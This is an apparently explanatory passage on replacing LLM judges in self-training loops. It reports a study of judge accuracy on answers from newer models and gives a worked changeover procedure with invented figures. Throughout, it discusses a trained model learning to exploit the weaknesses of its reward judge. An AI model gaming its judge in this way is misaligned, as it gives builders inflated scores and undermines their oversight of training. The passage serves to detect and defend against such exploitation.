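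Language-model judges can show that a gain isn't confined to the training judge, but not that it is real, since a trained model has already received inflated scores from benchmark judges as well as its training judge. A better test would be to train one model with a frozen judge and another with an updated judge from the same starting point, then have people compare the answers without knowing which model wrote them. With 1,000 comparisons, excluding ties, a true win rate of 55% would be clearly distinguishable from 50%.

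### Judges facing newer generators

Singh, Xu and colleagues (2026) studied how long a judge stays useful when nobody deliberately trains a model against it. In *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges*, they trained judges on answers from one set of language models and tested them on answers from another. Models in the older set solved 17% to 26% of a group of hard maths problems, and those in the newer set solved 42% to 50%.

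Each test pair contained a correct and an incorrect answer from the same model. A judge got credit only if it chose the correct answer in both orders. The researchers trained three base models with three methods each, giving nine judges per training set:

| Comparison on maths problems | Range across nine judges | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Judge trained on older models: change in accuracy from older to newer answers | −6.2 to −0.9 points | −3.6 |
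| Newer answers: advantage of training on newer rather than older models | +0.3 to +7.6 points | +4.1 |
| Older answers: advantage of training on newer rather than older models | −3.3 to +2.1 points | −1.1 |

The fall in the first row could have happened just because stronger models' mistakes are harder to detect. The second row is better evidence for replacing the judge, because it compares judges on the same kind of answers. Updating the training data helped all nine judges, though one gained almost nothing.

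Judges trained on newer answers lost little accuracy on older ones (last row), which matters for a builder who wants to rescore old outputs. Singh and colleagues also found that training on older and then newer answers gave a better balance than either set alone. This fits Wolf's finding that a builder should keep the earlier labels.

The judges did worse on questions that weren't in their training data, even when the answers came from the same models. A loop that changes its questions every round, as *J-Zero* does, therefore gives the judge both unfamiliar questions and unfamiliar answers.

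The decline would probably be larger in a self-training loop than in these results. None of the newer models had trained against the judges, so their answers were unfamiliar but not selected to exploit the judges' errors.

### A changeover procedure

A builder can replace the judge without losing track of progress by storing the questions and outputs from every round. The numbers below are invented.

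**Score a common set with both judges.** Take 200 wrong and 200 correct answers from the current model, with trusted labels that played no part in training either judge:

| | Old judge | New judge |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers accepted | 90 (45%) | 50 (25%) |
| Correct answers accepted | 184 (92%) | 176 (88%) |
| Discrimination | 0.47 | 0.63 |

The new judge is stricter with both kinds of answer, but its discrimination is clearly better. Suppose 40 of the wrong answers fool both judges, so that 50 fool only the old one and 10 fool only the new one. Because both judges scored the same answers, the standard error of the 20-point difference is

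$$\frac{\sqrt{50+10-(50-10)^2/200}}{200}=0.036.$$

The improvement is therefore more than five standard errors. However, the model can already produce the 40 shared errors, and the new judge will reward them from the first step. Before the changeover, a builder should read these answers, add similar examples to the new judge's training data, and then test the judge on fresh ones.

The builder should repeat the comparison on answers from earlier rounds and on worthless outputs, in case the new judge has lost an ability the old one had. If the loop uses a pass mark, the builder also needs to set a new one, because a score of 7 from the new judge may mean something different from a 7 from the old one.

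**Restate the old series.** Have the new judge score the stored outputs from every round:

| | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old judge | 5.8 | 6.4 | 6.9 | 7.1 |
| New judge | 5.1 | 5.6 | 5.9 | 5.8 |
| Old scores minus 1.3 | 4.5 | 5.1 | 5.6 | 5.8 |

Rescoring shows a total gain of only 0.7 points and a slight fall in the last round. The shortcut in the last row, which subtracts the judges' round 4 difference of 1.3 points from all the old scores, would show steady progress and a total gain of 1.3 points. The difference between the judges grew from 0.7 to 1.3 points, which would be consistent with the model learning to exploit the old judge. The builder should use the labels from the first step to decide whether to believe the new scores, and whether to continue from round 4 or go back to round 3.

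**Keep the old judge as a check.** After the changeover, the new judge supplies the reward and the old one scores a sample of outputs each round. Suppose the builder continues from round 4:

| | Round 4 | Round 5 | Round 6 | Round 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New judge | 5.8 | 6.3 | 6.8 | 7.4 |
| Old judge | 7.1 | 6.9 | 6.8 | 6.0 |

A small fall in the old judge's score can be a good sign, because the model may be dropping tricks that only the old judge rewarded. To explain the larger fall in round 7, the builder can label 100 outputs that the new judge accepts and the old one rejects. If 80 are correct, the old judge is probably out of date. If only 30 are correct, the model has probably found a weakness in the new judge, and training should pause.

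The old judge can do this job only while its scores are not used in the reward or to choose the checkpoint. The new judge also needs its own baseline measurements for the audit. Comparing its false-positive rate with the old judge's 45% would hide a serious decline, since the new judge's rate could rise from 25% to 40% and still look like an improvement.
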